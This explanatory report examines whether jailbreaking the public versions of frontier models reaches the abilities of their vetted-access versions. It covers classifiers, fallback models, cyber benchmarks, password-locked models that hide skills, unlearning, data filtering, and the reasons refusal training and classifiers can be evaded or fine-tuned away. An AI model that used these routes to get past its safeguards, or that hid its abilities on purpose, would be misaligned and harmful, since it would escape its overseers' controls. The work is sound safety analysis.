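# Whether a jailbreak gives the public version of an AI model the abilities of its limited-access version

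## Public and limited-access versions of one model

Two American AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, now offer some of their most powerful models in two versions. Anyone with an account can use the public version, which has safeguards (training, filters and account checks) that stop it from helping with dangerous tasks such as breaking into computer networks or designing a virus. The limited-access version has fewer safeguards or is a stronger model, and only users the developer has vetted, many of them security teams, can use it. The two versions behave much alike on ordinary work. The gap is the difference in what they will do for a user on dangerous tasks.

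A jailbreak is a way of using a model that gets past its safeguards. A jailbreak of a public version raises the worry that anyone who knows the method now has the same abilities as the vetted users of the limited-access version. The suspension of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model at the time, made that worry a practical matter in June 2026. Whether the worry is justified depends first on how developers build the two versions.

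### Weights, refusals, classifiers and fallback

A language model's abilities lie in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Two copies with the same weights have the same abilities, but users can get quite different results from them because a developer can put other software between the user and the model.

Refusal training changes the model's weights. The developer trains the model on requests it should decline until it declines them and similar ones. This changes how the model responds, but it is not designed to erase what the model knows. During training, Anthropic also has "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards, and it uses them in some tests of dangerous abilities.

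A classifier, by contrast, is a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it scores as dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one clearly. A probe first screens all traffic by checking the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes a text, and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A second language model then examines that traffic, and the combined results of the probe and the second model determine whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained the second model on harmful cyber exchanges, including some altered to resemble the jailbreaks that most worried the company, and on attacks from automated attackers. It weighted the data toward long tasks in which a model works through many steps by itself, because those make widespread abuse possible.

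Harmful and harmless requests can look the same in cybersecurity, because finding a flaw in a program is the first step towards both repairing and exploiting it. Developers therefore accept a safety margin, which means the classifier blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that it misses fewer harmful ones. Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because the model had become better at cyber tasks.

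In an arrangement called fallback, the system can pass a blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. For Fable 5, the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8, which, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Someone who uses a jailbreak to get a harmful answer after fallback therefore gets one limited by Opus 4.8's abilities. To get an answer from the stronger model, an attacker has to avoid triggering the classifier and then overcome the stronger model's own refusals.

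### Anthropic's Fable and Mythos

At first, Anthropic released only a limited-access model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to the members of Project Glasswing in April 2026. Glasswing is a programme for organisations that defend or maintain critical software. In early June it grew from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

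The first pair followed on 9 June. In its launch post, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, "but with the safeguards lifted in some areas". Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. Requests in these areas went to Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice. Anthropic said more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos. Glasswing members got Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic planned a different set of permissions for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards still on.

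At launch, another safeguard deliberately weakened Fable 5's answers to requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. Developers and researchers reacted angrily, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* (2026), and Anthropic then switched to open refusal or fallback for these requests too.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September. Anthropic described their relation more exactly than before, as two configurations "sharing identical model weights". It also loosened the restrictions slightly, letting users at every level of access search source code for vulnerabilities. The newest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes them as one underlying model. Blocked cyber requests still fall back to Opus 4.8, while blocked biology requests now go to the newer Opus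 5. In early testing Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, the reduction came from narrowing the safety margin, the range of harmless requests blocked as a precaution.

Mythos has the same weights as Fable, so it also has any refusal training that Fable has. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. An attacker who disabled only Fable's classifiers would therefore have the equivalent of Mythos, which still refuses some requests and is more restricted than the helpful-only version.

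Access to Mythos has changed more than the model itself. On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had offered a single level of access to less capable Claude models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the public models block most cyber work to limit what malicious users can do, but defenders need the same abilities. The programme now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos. The rules below come from Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*.

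| Tier | Work that it opens up | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a reported vulnerability is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, simulated attacks, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) | Organisations only | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations only | Up to 25 |

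An independent researcher on an ordinary paid plan can apply for the bottom tier with a government photo ID, perhaps a live selfie, and a description of the work, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Red Team applicants must show evidence such as offensive-security certificates or published research, and must attest to background checks and organisation-controlled devices. Anthropic and the US government review each application for the top tier together, though Glasswing's existing members moved there without a new review for the models they already used, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data at every tier. Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse.

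Biomedical researchers have a separate route, the Life Sciences Verification Program. Claude Enterprise customers in neither programme can use Mythos 5.2 indirectly through Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities. On 30 November, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to verified US public-sector security teams on Amazon's government cloud (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

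The gap between the public and limited-access versions therefore depends on the access tier. A jailbroken Fable might do as much as Defense Access allows but still far less than Red Team Access allows, even though both tiers use the same weights. In one Anthropic test of another model, Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards interrupted 46 of 50 attempts under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access.

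### OpenAI's Astra and its Cyber models

OpenAI separates its public and limited-access versions differently. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, offered vetted users models that refuse less. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) describes this model as a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned for defensive security work. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights, so the public and limited-access versions were related but no longer the same model.

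GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, was the first to reach "Critical", the highest level on the company's scale of cyber risk. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that OpenAI first released the model to a limited group of companies in Daybreak, a programme that gives vetted organisations AI tools for security work, while paying ChatGPT users waited. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while the limited-access version gives a small group of vetted users more help with them.

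On 5 November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with extra training for vulnerability research. It is open to selected customers of Daybreak Red, the tier for authorised offensive work, and OpenAI plans to extend it to all approved customers in that tier, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. By default, API requests must come from approved networks. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request", according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which cites the trade publication CyberScoop. Outsiders have verified little of this comparison. If the claim is right, even a perfect jailbreak of Astra would not make it as capable as GPT-6 Cyber on most cyber tasks, though Astra without its refusals may still be dangerous.

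### The argument in five premises

"A jailbreak closes the gap" sounds like one claim. For it to be true, five things have to hold together.

1. **The public version still holds the ability.** For Fable and Mythos this follows from the identical weights. For Astra and GPT-6 Cyber it holds only in part, since some of the skill comes from training that Astra never had.
2. **An attacker can bypass the safeguards.** With Fable this means getting past the classifiers as well as the model's own refusals, because a request that the classifiers catch never gets an answer from the strong model.
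3. **The bypass covers enough of the dangerous tasks.** A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else. A universal jailbreak lets a user treat the model as if its safeguards were absent, and only something close to that resembles having the limited-access version.
4. **The model's skill survives the bypass.** A model may answer under a jailbreak and answer badly. The share of normal performance that it loses in this way is the jailbreak tax.
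5. **The attacker keeps access long enough to use it.** A serious cyberattack can take many sessions, and the developer may close the account or repair the safeguard in the meantime.

Someone who is 80% sure of each of the five premises, and treats them as independent, should be only about 33% sure of the conclusion. The right figure would be somewhat higher, because the premises are probably not independent. For example, an attacker good enough to find a universal jailbreak is more likely to hide it well. People often report a demonstration that settles one premise as if it settled all five. A screenshot of a forbidden answer is evidence for the second premise, but very weak evidence for the third or the fifth.

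All of this is a matter of degree, except perhaps the first premise in Fable's case. A jailbreak that works on a third of dangerous tasks, for a day, with some loss of skill, closes part of the gap between the public and limited-access versions. People disagree about how much of the gap has to close before the two-version arrangement has failed.

### Three views of the gap

On one view, because the two versions share the same weights, the gap between them is exactly as strong as the filter on the public one. Nachez, in *Same model, different safeguards*, describes Fable's safeguards as a layer that Anthropic applies when the model runs, separate from the weights. If that layer is all that stands between the public and Mythos, then releasing Fable amounts to releasing Mythos behind a filter, and the only remaining question is how well the filter works. Anthropic supplied some of the case for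 caution. In early June 2026, it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that general release would need highly robust safeguards that, to its knowledge, no AI developer had yet built. Within about a week it launched Fable 5 and called its safeguards robust enough. Both statements may have been sincere, since the new classifiers had taken months of work, but the short interval raises the question of what had changed. The weakness of this view is that it explains where the gap lies but not how strong it is, and a filter can be good enough for what it protects.

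Anthropic's position is that the gap holds as long as bypasses stay narrow, difficult and quickly caught. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic conceded that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and said it aimed to make any that remain "sufficiently slow and costly that we can detect and prevent them before" anyone uses them at scale. It introduced 30-day data retention with Fable for this reason, because a company can't catch an attack spread over many requests if it has kept no record of them. People who take this view can accept that jailbreaks exist but deny that they usually meet the third and fifth premises. However, the position depends heavily on the phrase "at scale". Someone who wants a single working exploit for a single target may need a bypass for only a few hours, while a criminal group that wants to break into thousands of companies needs one that lasts.

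Under the third view, the effect of a jailbreak is measured by uplift, which is help towards a harmful goal beyond what a person could get from other available tools. A jailbroken Fable that does no more than Opus 4.8 or an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and alter) gives no uplift, even if all five premises are true. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports complaints from some security researchers that the limits on Daybreak's tier for defenders leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Anthropic reasons similarly when it concludes that Fable 5.1, with its safeguards working, gives no uplift on cyber tasks over Opus 4.8.

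But this test can just as easily count against the developer. Anthropic justified Fable's safeguards by arguing that models of this class could give malicious users help they could not find elsewhere. If that was correct in June 2026, a broad jailbreak of Fable 5 would have mattered a great deal then, and the same jailbreak will matter less once freely available models catch up.

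## How large the gap is and where it lies

Fable and Mythos have identical weights, which establishes the first premise, that the public version still has the dangerous ability. How much a jailbreak would help an attacker depends on how much better Mythos is than the fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, which is also public. If Mythos were only slightly better at attacking computers, even a perfect jailbreak of Fable would add very little to what an attacker could already do with Opus 4.8.

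### Four tests of cyber skill

In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic compares Mythos 5, with its safeguards off, to Opus 4.8 on four tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw in open-source software from a short description (1,507 tasks, one try each) | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Find a flaw in patched software without hints, then begin to exploit it (about 830 starting points in 228 projects) | 80.0% reach a crash, 32.4% a way to write to memory | 61.5% reach a crash, 18.2% a way to write to memory |
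| ExploitBench | Turn a known flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into an exploit (41 flaws, 16 milestones each) | 10.75 milestones on average | 5.56 milestones on average |
| Firefox 147 | Turn known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into a working exploit (50 groups of crashes) | 88.4% | 8.8% |

The gap is mostly in exploiting flaws, and much less in finding them. Opus 4.8 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at reproducing a flaw that someone has described to it. It falls further behind when it has to find the flaw alone, and further again when it has to gain some control over the program's memory. At the top grade of OSS-Fuzz, where the model takes over what the program does next, Mythos 5 succeeded on 13 targets. Opus 4.8's best result was a single run at the middle grade.

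The largest difference, 88.4% for Mythos 5 against 8.8% for Opus 4.8, comes from a test on Firefox 147. Anthropic gave each model crashes that an older Claude model had found in that version of the browser, and asked it to turn one into an exploit that could read a secret file and copy it elsewhere. Mythos 5 did so in 221 of 250 trials. Opus 4.8 often gained control of some of the processor's registers but rarely finished. The test leaves out the browser's outer defences, including the sandbox that walls off web pages from the rest of the computer, so the scores don't measure what share of computers running Firefox 147 either model could break into, or how much better Mythos 5 is at hacking overall.

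The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran broader tests on early copies of Mythos 5, and Anthropic quotes its findings in the card. On a simulated company network, the model completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts. No model had yet completed a similar network with basic defences added, although Mythos 5 reached step 21 of 23 more consistently than any other. AISI concluded that the model can attack small, weakly secured company networks once it is inside. The simulations had no human defenders, so the results probably overstate what the model could do against a real company, though AISI also thought a larger computing budget would have helped it.

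Fable 5 has almost no cyber scores of its own. Anthropic left them out because the classifiers fired so consistently that Fable's results were nearly the same as Opus 4.8's. The exception is a count from ExploitBench, where the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs. Anthropic's launch post also describes a test in which Fable 5 was set to block requests outright, with no fallback, and made no progress on the cyber tasks. According to Endor Labs, a software-security company, the launch graph covered four tests: Firefox, OSS-Fuzz, CyberGym and CyScenarioBench.

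Nobody in the test that produced the zero tried to evade the safeguards, so the result shows that the classifiers recognise plain attempts at hacking but not whether they recognise disguised ones. The ExploitBench count also needs qualifying, because the safeguards took 27 turns on average, out of a budget of 300, to flag a run. Until then, the strong model was working on the exploit. Perhaps it was only reading code and setting up tools, but the user had already seen its output by the time the run was blocked.

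Another reason to treat the table as approximate is that, at least on ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 also ran with its safeguards off, while ordinary users get it with them on. The table therefore understates the gap between the public and limited-access versions for someone who jailbreaks nothing, though it is about right for someone who jailbreaks only Opus 4.8.

### Other subjects and newer models

The gap is very small on ordinary work. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of real software engineering problems, Anthropic reports 80.3% for Mythos 5 and 80% for Fable 5. Both scored 85.0% on a test of operating a computer. The gap is larger near the edge of the blocked subjects. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests general work at a command line, Fable scored 84.3% and Mythos scored 88.0%, and the safeguards interrupted 20.9% of Fable's trials.

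The evidence for a gap is thinner in biology. On the harder part of BioMysteryBench, a life-sciences test, Mythos 5 scored 46.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 40%. In a blind comparison of molecular biology hypotheses, Anthropic's scientists preferred those from Mythos to those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Mythos did better in both cases, but neither result measures how much a model could help with a weapon, and neither shows a gap close to the tenfold one in the Firefox test.

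The gap also changes as Anthropic updates its public and limited-access models. Claude Opus 5, a later public model, is better than Opus 4.8 at identifying vulnerabilities but still, in Anthropic's words, "substantially behind Mythos 5 in its ability to exploit them". Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal cyber tests and substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of them. The tests include ExploitGym, a benchmark covering 898 patched vulnerabilities that Anthropic helped several universities develop. Since Fable 5.2 still sends blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8, the cyber gap has probably not narrowed since June and may have grown. Using Opus 5 as the fallback would narrow it, mainly for finding vulnerabilities.

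### Five places where a restriction can lie

An attacker can't tell from a large gap in scores how to close it, because a developer can hold back an ability in several ways that look alike from outside. In each case, a user who asks for something dangerous gets a refusal or a poor answer, but the methods differ in what they leave for a jailbreak to recover.

| Where the restriction lies | What the answering model's weights hold | What a jailbreak could recover |
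|---|---|---|
| A classifier outside the model | The full ability | All of it, as long as the classifier lets the conversation through |
| Refusal training | The full ability | Most of it, if the model can be brought to answer |
| Suppression in the weights | Often much of the ability, in a form that is hard to reach | Some of it by prompting, usually more by retraining |
| Training data with the subject filtered out | Little beyond what related material teaches | Very little, unless the attacker supplies the missing knowledge |
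| A smaller or weaker model | That model's own ability | That ability and no more |

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't itself supply the ability. Asking a model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not, because the dictionary would do part of the work. By this definition, a jailbreak can bring out an ability the model possesses, but an attacker who has to supply the ability in the prompt is not bringing it out of the model.

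Fable and Mythos share their weights, so the whole gap between them comes from the classifiers and the fallback to a weaker model, not from refusal training, suppression or data filtering. With OpenAI's pair, part of the gap comes from GPT-6 Cyber's extra training.

Suppression and filtering are the main proposals for building a public version in which the first premise is false. If they worked well enough, a developer could publish a model without relying on a classifier to block access to dangerous abilities.

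### Suppressed abilities

Greenblatt and colleagues tested how hard it is to recover a deliberately hidden ability. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a weaker model. For coding, a DeepSeek model learned to imitate the poor answers of Pythia-1B, which is about a seventh of its size. They also hid skills in mathematics, multiple-choice questions and criticism of faulty code. Then they tried to recover the hidden skills by fine-tuning, without using the password.

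Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Unlocking one subject also tended to unlock others, even when each had its own password. When they had no demonstrations and could only mark answers right or wrong, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the coding skill. It did worse on mathematics because the locked model gave almost no correct answers to reward.

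A lock added at the end of training may be easy to remove because it is shallow. Tiny models that learned the locked behaviour from the start, on a toy task of applying simple functions to numbers, could still be unlocked, but this took two to four times as much data.

These recoveries are limited evidence about jailbreaks because they all changed the model's weights, which someone who can only send text to a hosted model cannot do. Greenblatt and colleagues call their models a poor fit for studying jailbreaks, since they made no effort to make the locks resist prompting. The experiment is good evidence that poor answers can conceal a strong model, but it provides little evidence about how often a clever prompt would reveal one.

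Developers who seriously want to suppress dangerous knowledge use unlearning, further training meant to remove a subject from a finished model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a related method called circuit breaking in *Deep Ignorance*. It trains the model so that text on a forbidden subject scrambles its internal activations, while activations on other subjects stay the same. The forbidden subject was biology related to biological weapons, and they measured the model's knowledge of it with harmless stand-in questions.

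Circuit breaking did well against prompts but badly against retraining. It beat data filtering when the attacker put example questions and answers in the prompt, though it did somewhat worse on average against prompts that a computer had optimised. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the suppression. Those articles were not chosen to teach anything about biological weapons, so the best explanation is that the knowledge had been in the weights all along and the fine-tuning disturbed whatever was suppressing it.

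O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer have consistently undone earlier methods for making models resist tampering. Suppression may still be useful for a hosted model, because attackers can only send it prompts. It is much weaker for a model whose weights anyone can download, though trained refusals are even easier to remove from such a model.

### Abilities the model never learned

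The alternative is to keep the subject out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on about 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). For the filtered models, they first searched the data for terms associated with dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed every document that contained enough of these terms, about 8.4% of the main training set. A less strict version used a classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

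The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, but scored at about the level of chance on biology questions when they weren't shown a list of options. The researchers withheld the options because always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the original multiple-choice test. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models protected only after training, and that the Wikipedia articles that had undone circuit breaking had no effect on them.

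The result is impressive, but the attack ran for only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and a well-funded group could use far more computing power. After filtering, restoring the missing knowledge takes substantial resources, but these results don't show that it is impossible.

An easier way around filtering is to supply the missing information in the prompt. When given a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well, because they lacked the facts but could still read and reason about them. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but combining the supplied passage with fine-tuning beat every defence tested. The harm from supplied passages may be limited in practice, since someone who can find the right document could also read it without a model's help. How limited depends on how much of the work is in finding the document and how much is in understanding it.

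The same weakness suggests a different way to build the two versions. O'Brien and colleagues note that a company could train one model without the dangerous knowledge and connect it to a specialist database only for users it trusts. Jailbreaking the public version would not give access to the database, because that version would have neither a connection to it nor the knowledge it contains.

Later work tested finer filtering across a range of model sizes. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that a model could still learn from the rest of a history article that contained one medical sentence. They filtered out medicine, as a harmless substitute for dangerous subjects, and tried to leave biology intact. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only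 as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. The effect grew with model size, and the filtered models scored around chance on multiple-choice medical exams. They also found filtering ten times more robust to hostile fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method.

*DETER* (2026), a follow-up from November, takes filtering as its baseline and examines whether the discarded text could be used to make a model even harder to retrain. It also cites Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering works less well if it begins partway through training, as one would expect if knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it.

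A company that uses filtering would have to train a second model for the vetted users who need the ability, at a cost that few could justify. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, try to get both versions from a single training run by adding a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. Text about virology, for instance, always updates the virology module but updates the shared part of the network only some of the time, so most knowledge specific to virology ends up in that module. The company can then switch the module off for the public and on for approved users.

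Roland and colleagues score a model on each subject by the fraction of a normal training run needed to do equally well, so a score of 1 matches an ordinary model. In a first test on children's stories, the subjects they kept scored 0.95 on average, while a subject they switched off scored 0.61, about the same as the 0.65 from filtering. Both of the lower scores are well above zero, presumably because children's stories have a lot in common whatever their subject. They then trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. It matched filtering in both the abilities it kept and those it lost. In a separate series of models, the separation between kept and lost abilities grew with scale, up to 5 billion parameters. They tested recovery of the lost abilities with only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning, and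 they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover them in part.

If this works on the largest models, it would undercut the first premise, because a jailbreak of the public version would reach a model with the module switched off. One reason for caution is that the models tested are far smaller than Fable or Astra, although the trends with size are encouraging. A second reason, more serious for cybersecurity, is that nearly all the experiments measured knowledge of a subject, or how well a model predicts text about it, whereas writing an exploit is a skill that draws heavily on ordinary programming. Anthropic says that it did not specifically train Opus 5 for cyber tasks and that the model's cyber skill probably comes from general improvement. A developer can't filter out general improvement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly says that filtering seems to work better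 for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. The evidence suggests that filtering is more promising for biology than for hacking, but it doesn't support an unqualified yes for biology or no for hacking.

### When the weaker model answers

Because of fallback, when someone posts a working exploit and says that Fable 5 wrote it, Opus 4.8 may have written it instead. In that case, the exploit is no evidence of whether the jailbreak gave access to Mythos's abilities.

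Users can usually find out which model answered. In Anthropic's own apps, a notice names the model that took over, though a screenshot can leave it out. Developers who connect their own software get a blocked request by default, with a reason attached. If they turn on automatic fallback to another model, the response records the switch. But developers can write their own fallback instead, and then the people using their product may not know which model they are talking to.

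When the record is missing, the task gives some evidence of which model did the work. The estimates here use the success rates from the tests above, ignore any skill lost under the jailbreak, and start with Fable and Opus 4.8 equally likely. If a model produces a working exploit on its first attempt at a task like Firefox 147, the probability that it was Fable, the stronger model, is about 91%. For reproducing a flaw on a task like CyberGym, the probability is about 52%, barely above the starting 50%. People rarely report their failures, so a reported success may not have been the first attempt. If the Firefox exploit was one success among five independent attempts, the probability that it came from Fable drops to about 73%, because Opus 4.8 would succeed at least once in five attempts about 37% of the time.

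The same caution applies to the tests that developers use to look for jailbreaks. Anthropic designed its own set of hacking tasks so that the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete them. That was sensible, because a failure then points to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. But completing such a task only proves that someone got past the safeguards, not that they got anything a weaker model couldn't have given them.

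Two models can also each do part of a long task. On Terminal-Bench, once the safeguards stopped Fable, Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the trial. An attacker might get the difficult planning from Fable before the block and the routine work from Opus 4.8 afterwards. How much this helps depends on when the difficult parts come. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 tended to fail near the end, at the step from partial control to a finished exploit, so an attacker who lost Fable before that step would be without it when they needed it most.

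### The hidden safeguard on AI development

The safeguard that secretly weakened Fable 5's answers about building advanced AI posed a different problem, because Fable itself was still answering. Anthropic now describes the method as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and gives few details. The fullest account of the original text comes from jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki, so it deserves some caution. According to the wiki, Anthropic altered the prompt, used steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal activations to push its answers in a chosen direction), or attached a small set of extra trained weights. The wiki also reports that the safeguard affected about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

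If that account is right, the restriction was closest to suppression, but it applied only while the model was handling certain requests. The weights still held the full ability, so someone who phrased a request so that it didn't trigger the safeguard would have gotten the model's full ability, much as the right password brings out the full skill of a password-locked model.

The safeguard would have been hard to detect. Someone who gets a refusal or a fallback notice knows that the attempt failed and can try again, but someone who gets a mediocre answer can't easily tell whether the safeguard is on, the question was badly put, or the model is weak in the subject. That uncertainty would slow down an attacker, but it would equally mislead an honest researcher who set off the safeguard by accident, or an outside tester who measured Fable's skill at AI development and concluded that it had little.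 The concealment may not have been perfect, since Anthropic says that early prototypes caused repeated failures of reasoning, which a careful user might have noticed.

Nobody had time to find out, because Anthropic had replaced the safeguard with a classifier and open fallback by 11 June, two days after the launch. The classifier covers work such as building the systems that train large models and designing the chips they run on. A jailbreak now has to keep Fable itself answering, and users of Anthropic's own apps can see whether Fable is still the model answering.

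## Ways safeguards are bypassed or removed

The second premise is that an attacker can bypass the safeguards. How hard this is depends heavily on the attacker's access to the model. Fable 5 and Astra are hosted, meaning they run on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and users can only exchange messages with them. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can change the model itself. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's attempts to break safeguards, Davies (2025) names differences in access as one reason the state of jailbreaking is hard to follow from outside.

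| What the attacker can touch | Safeguards that can fail | Safeguards that remain | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The words sent to a hosted model | Refusal training, and the classifiers if they misread the conversation | Account checks, stored records, later review | Skill and patience, but only an ordinary account |
| Many automated queries to a hosted model | The same ones, through repeated attempts | The same ones, with far more failed attempts to notice | Some programming skill, and money for the queries |
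| A fine-tuning service run by the developer | Refusal training, in the customer's own copy of the model | Screening of the training examples, classifiers, account checks | An account with access to such a service, and often little money |
| The weights | Refusal training, classifiers, fallback, account checks | Only gaps in what the model has learned | A copy of the weights, suitable hardware, modest skill |

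Refusal training is the one safeguard that can fail in all four cases.

### Why refusal training fails

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for jailbreaks that researchers still use. The first is that a model's training goals compete. Developers train a model to predict text and follow instructions, but also to refuse dangerous requests. An attacker can word a request so that refusing would conflict with the training to predict text and follow instructions, and the model answers if that training has the stronger effect.

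The second cause is that safety training covers far fewer situations than general training. A large model learns to handle requests in a wide variety of forms, but its safety training includes examples of only some of them. When a dangerous request arrives in one of the other forms, the model may answer it instead of refusing.

Wei and colleagues built attacks on each cause and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on all 32 requests in a set from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, the kind of request the companies had specifically trained against. In one control experiment, they reversed the instructions meant to make the goals compete, and the attack no longer produced any forbidden answers. This is fairly good evidence for the first cause, because it shows that not just any strange wording would have worked. But they counted every on-topic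 answer as a success, whatever its quality, and all three models are now very old.

More recent evidence fits both causes. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, reported in CTC Sentinel (2026) on a pilot test of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Testers asked the models for help with terrorism in single questions, with no jailbreak and no second attempt. When the testers changed the stated purpose from causing harm to doing research but kept the technical content the same, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. Hadley attributes the increase to a conflict between helping a researcher and refusing a terrorist.

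Some of that increase may be reasonable, since a stated purpose is evidence about who is asking, and a model that ignored it would be useless to real researchers. But the model can't check the claim, and a terrorist can easily make the same one. The identity checks in the limited-access programmes provide some of the missing evidence.

In the same pilot, the models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. Hadley thinks developers built the safeguards around the questions they expected, which would be an example of the second cause. Developers may instead have chosen to allow many of these requests because they resemble harmless ones.

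*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the second cause by combining techniques that a model resists individually. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to refine the account by relating failures to the kinds of language in a model's training. It calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says researchers still don't understand well enough why particular attacks work.

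Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that making models larger would not by itself stop jailbreaks, because training would still reward conflicting things and larger models may have more abilities that safety training fails to cover. So far the evidence mostly supports this. In a public competition that the UK AI Security Institute ran with the company Grey Swan AI, more capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak, and scores on a science test accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes the real improvements in robustness to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training against attacks.

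### Attacks through ordinary messages

An attacker who gets Fable 5 to stop refusing must still get past the classifiers, and Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that users can sometimes trick the classifiers with unusual prompts. For this to work, the classifiers must rate both the prompt and the answer as harmless, while the strong model must still interpret the prompt as the real request.

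Wei and colleagues' second cause can apply to classifiers as well as to refusals. They argued that a safeguard should be as sophisticated as the model it protects, because otherwise attackers will use abilities that the safeguard lacks. Anthropic describes its classifiers as smaller AI systems, which is the imbalance they warned about. The probe in Fable 5.1 may reduce this imbalance, because it draws on some of the strong model's own understanding. But the probe presumably also learned from a limited set of examples, so it could miss dangerous conversations unlike any of them.

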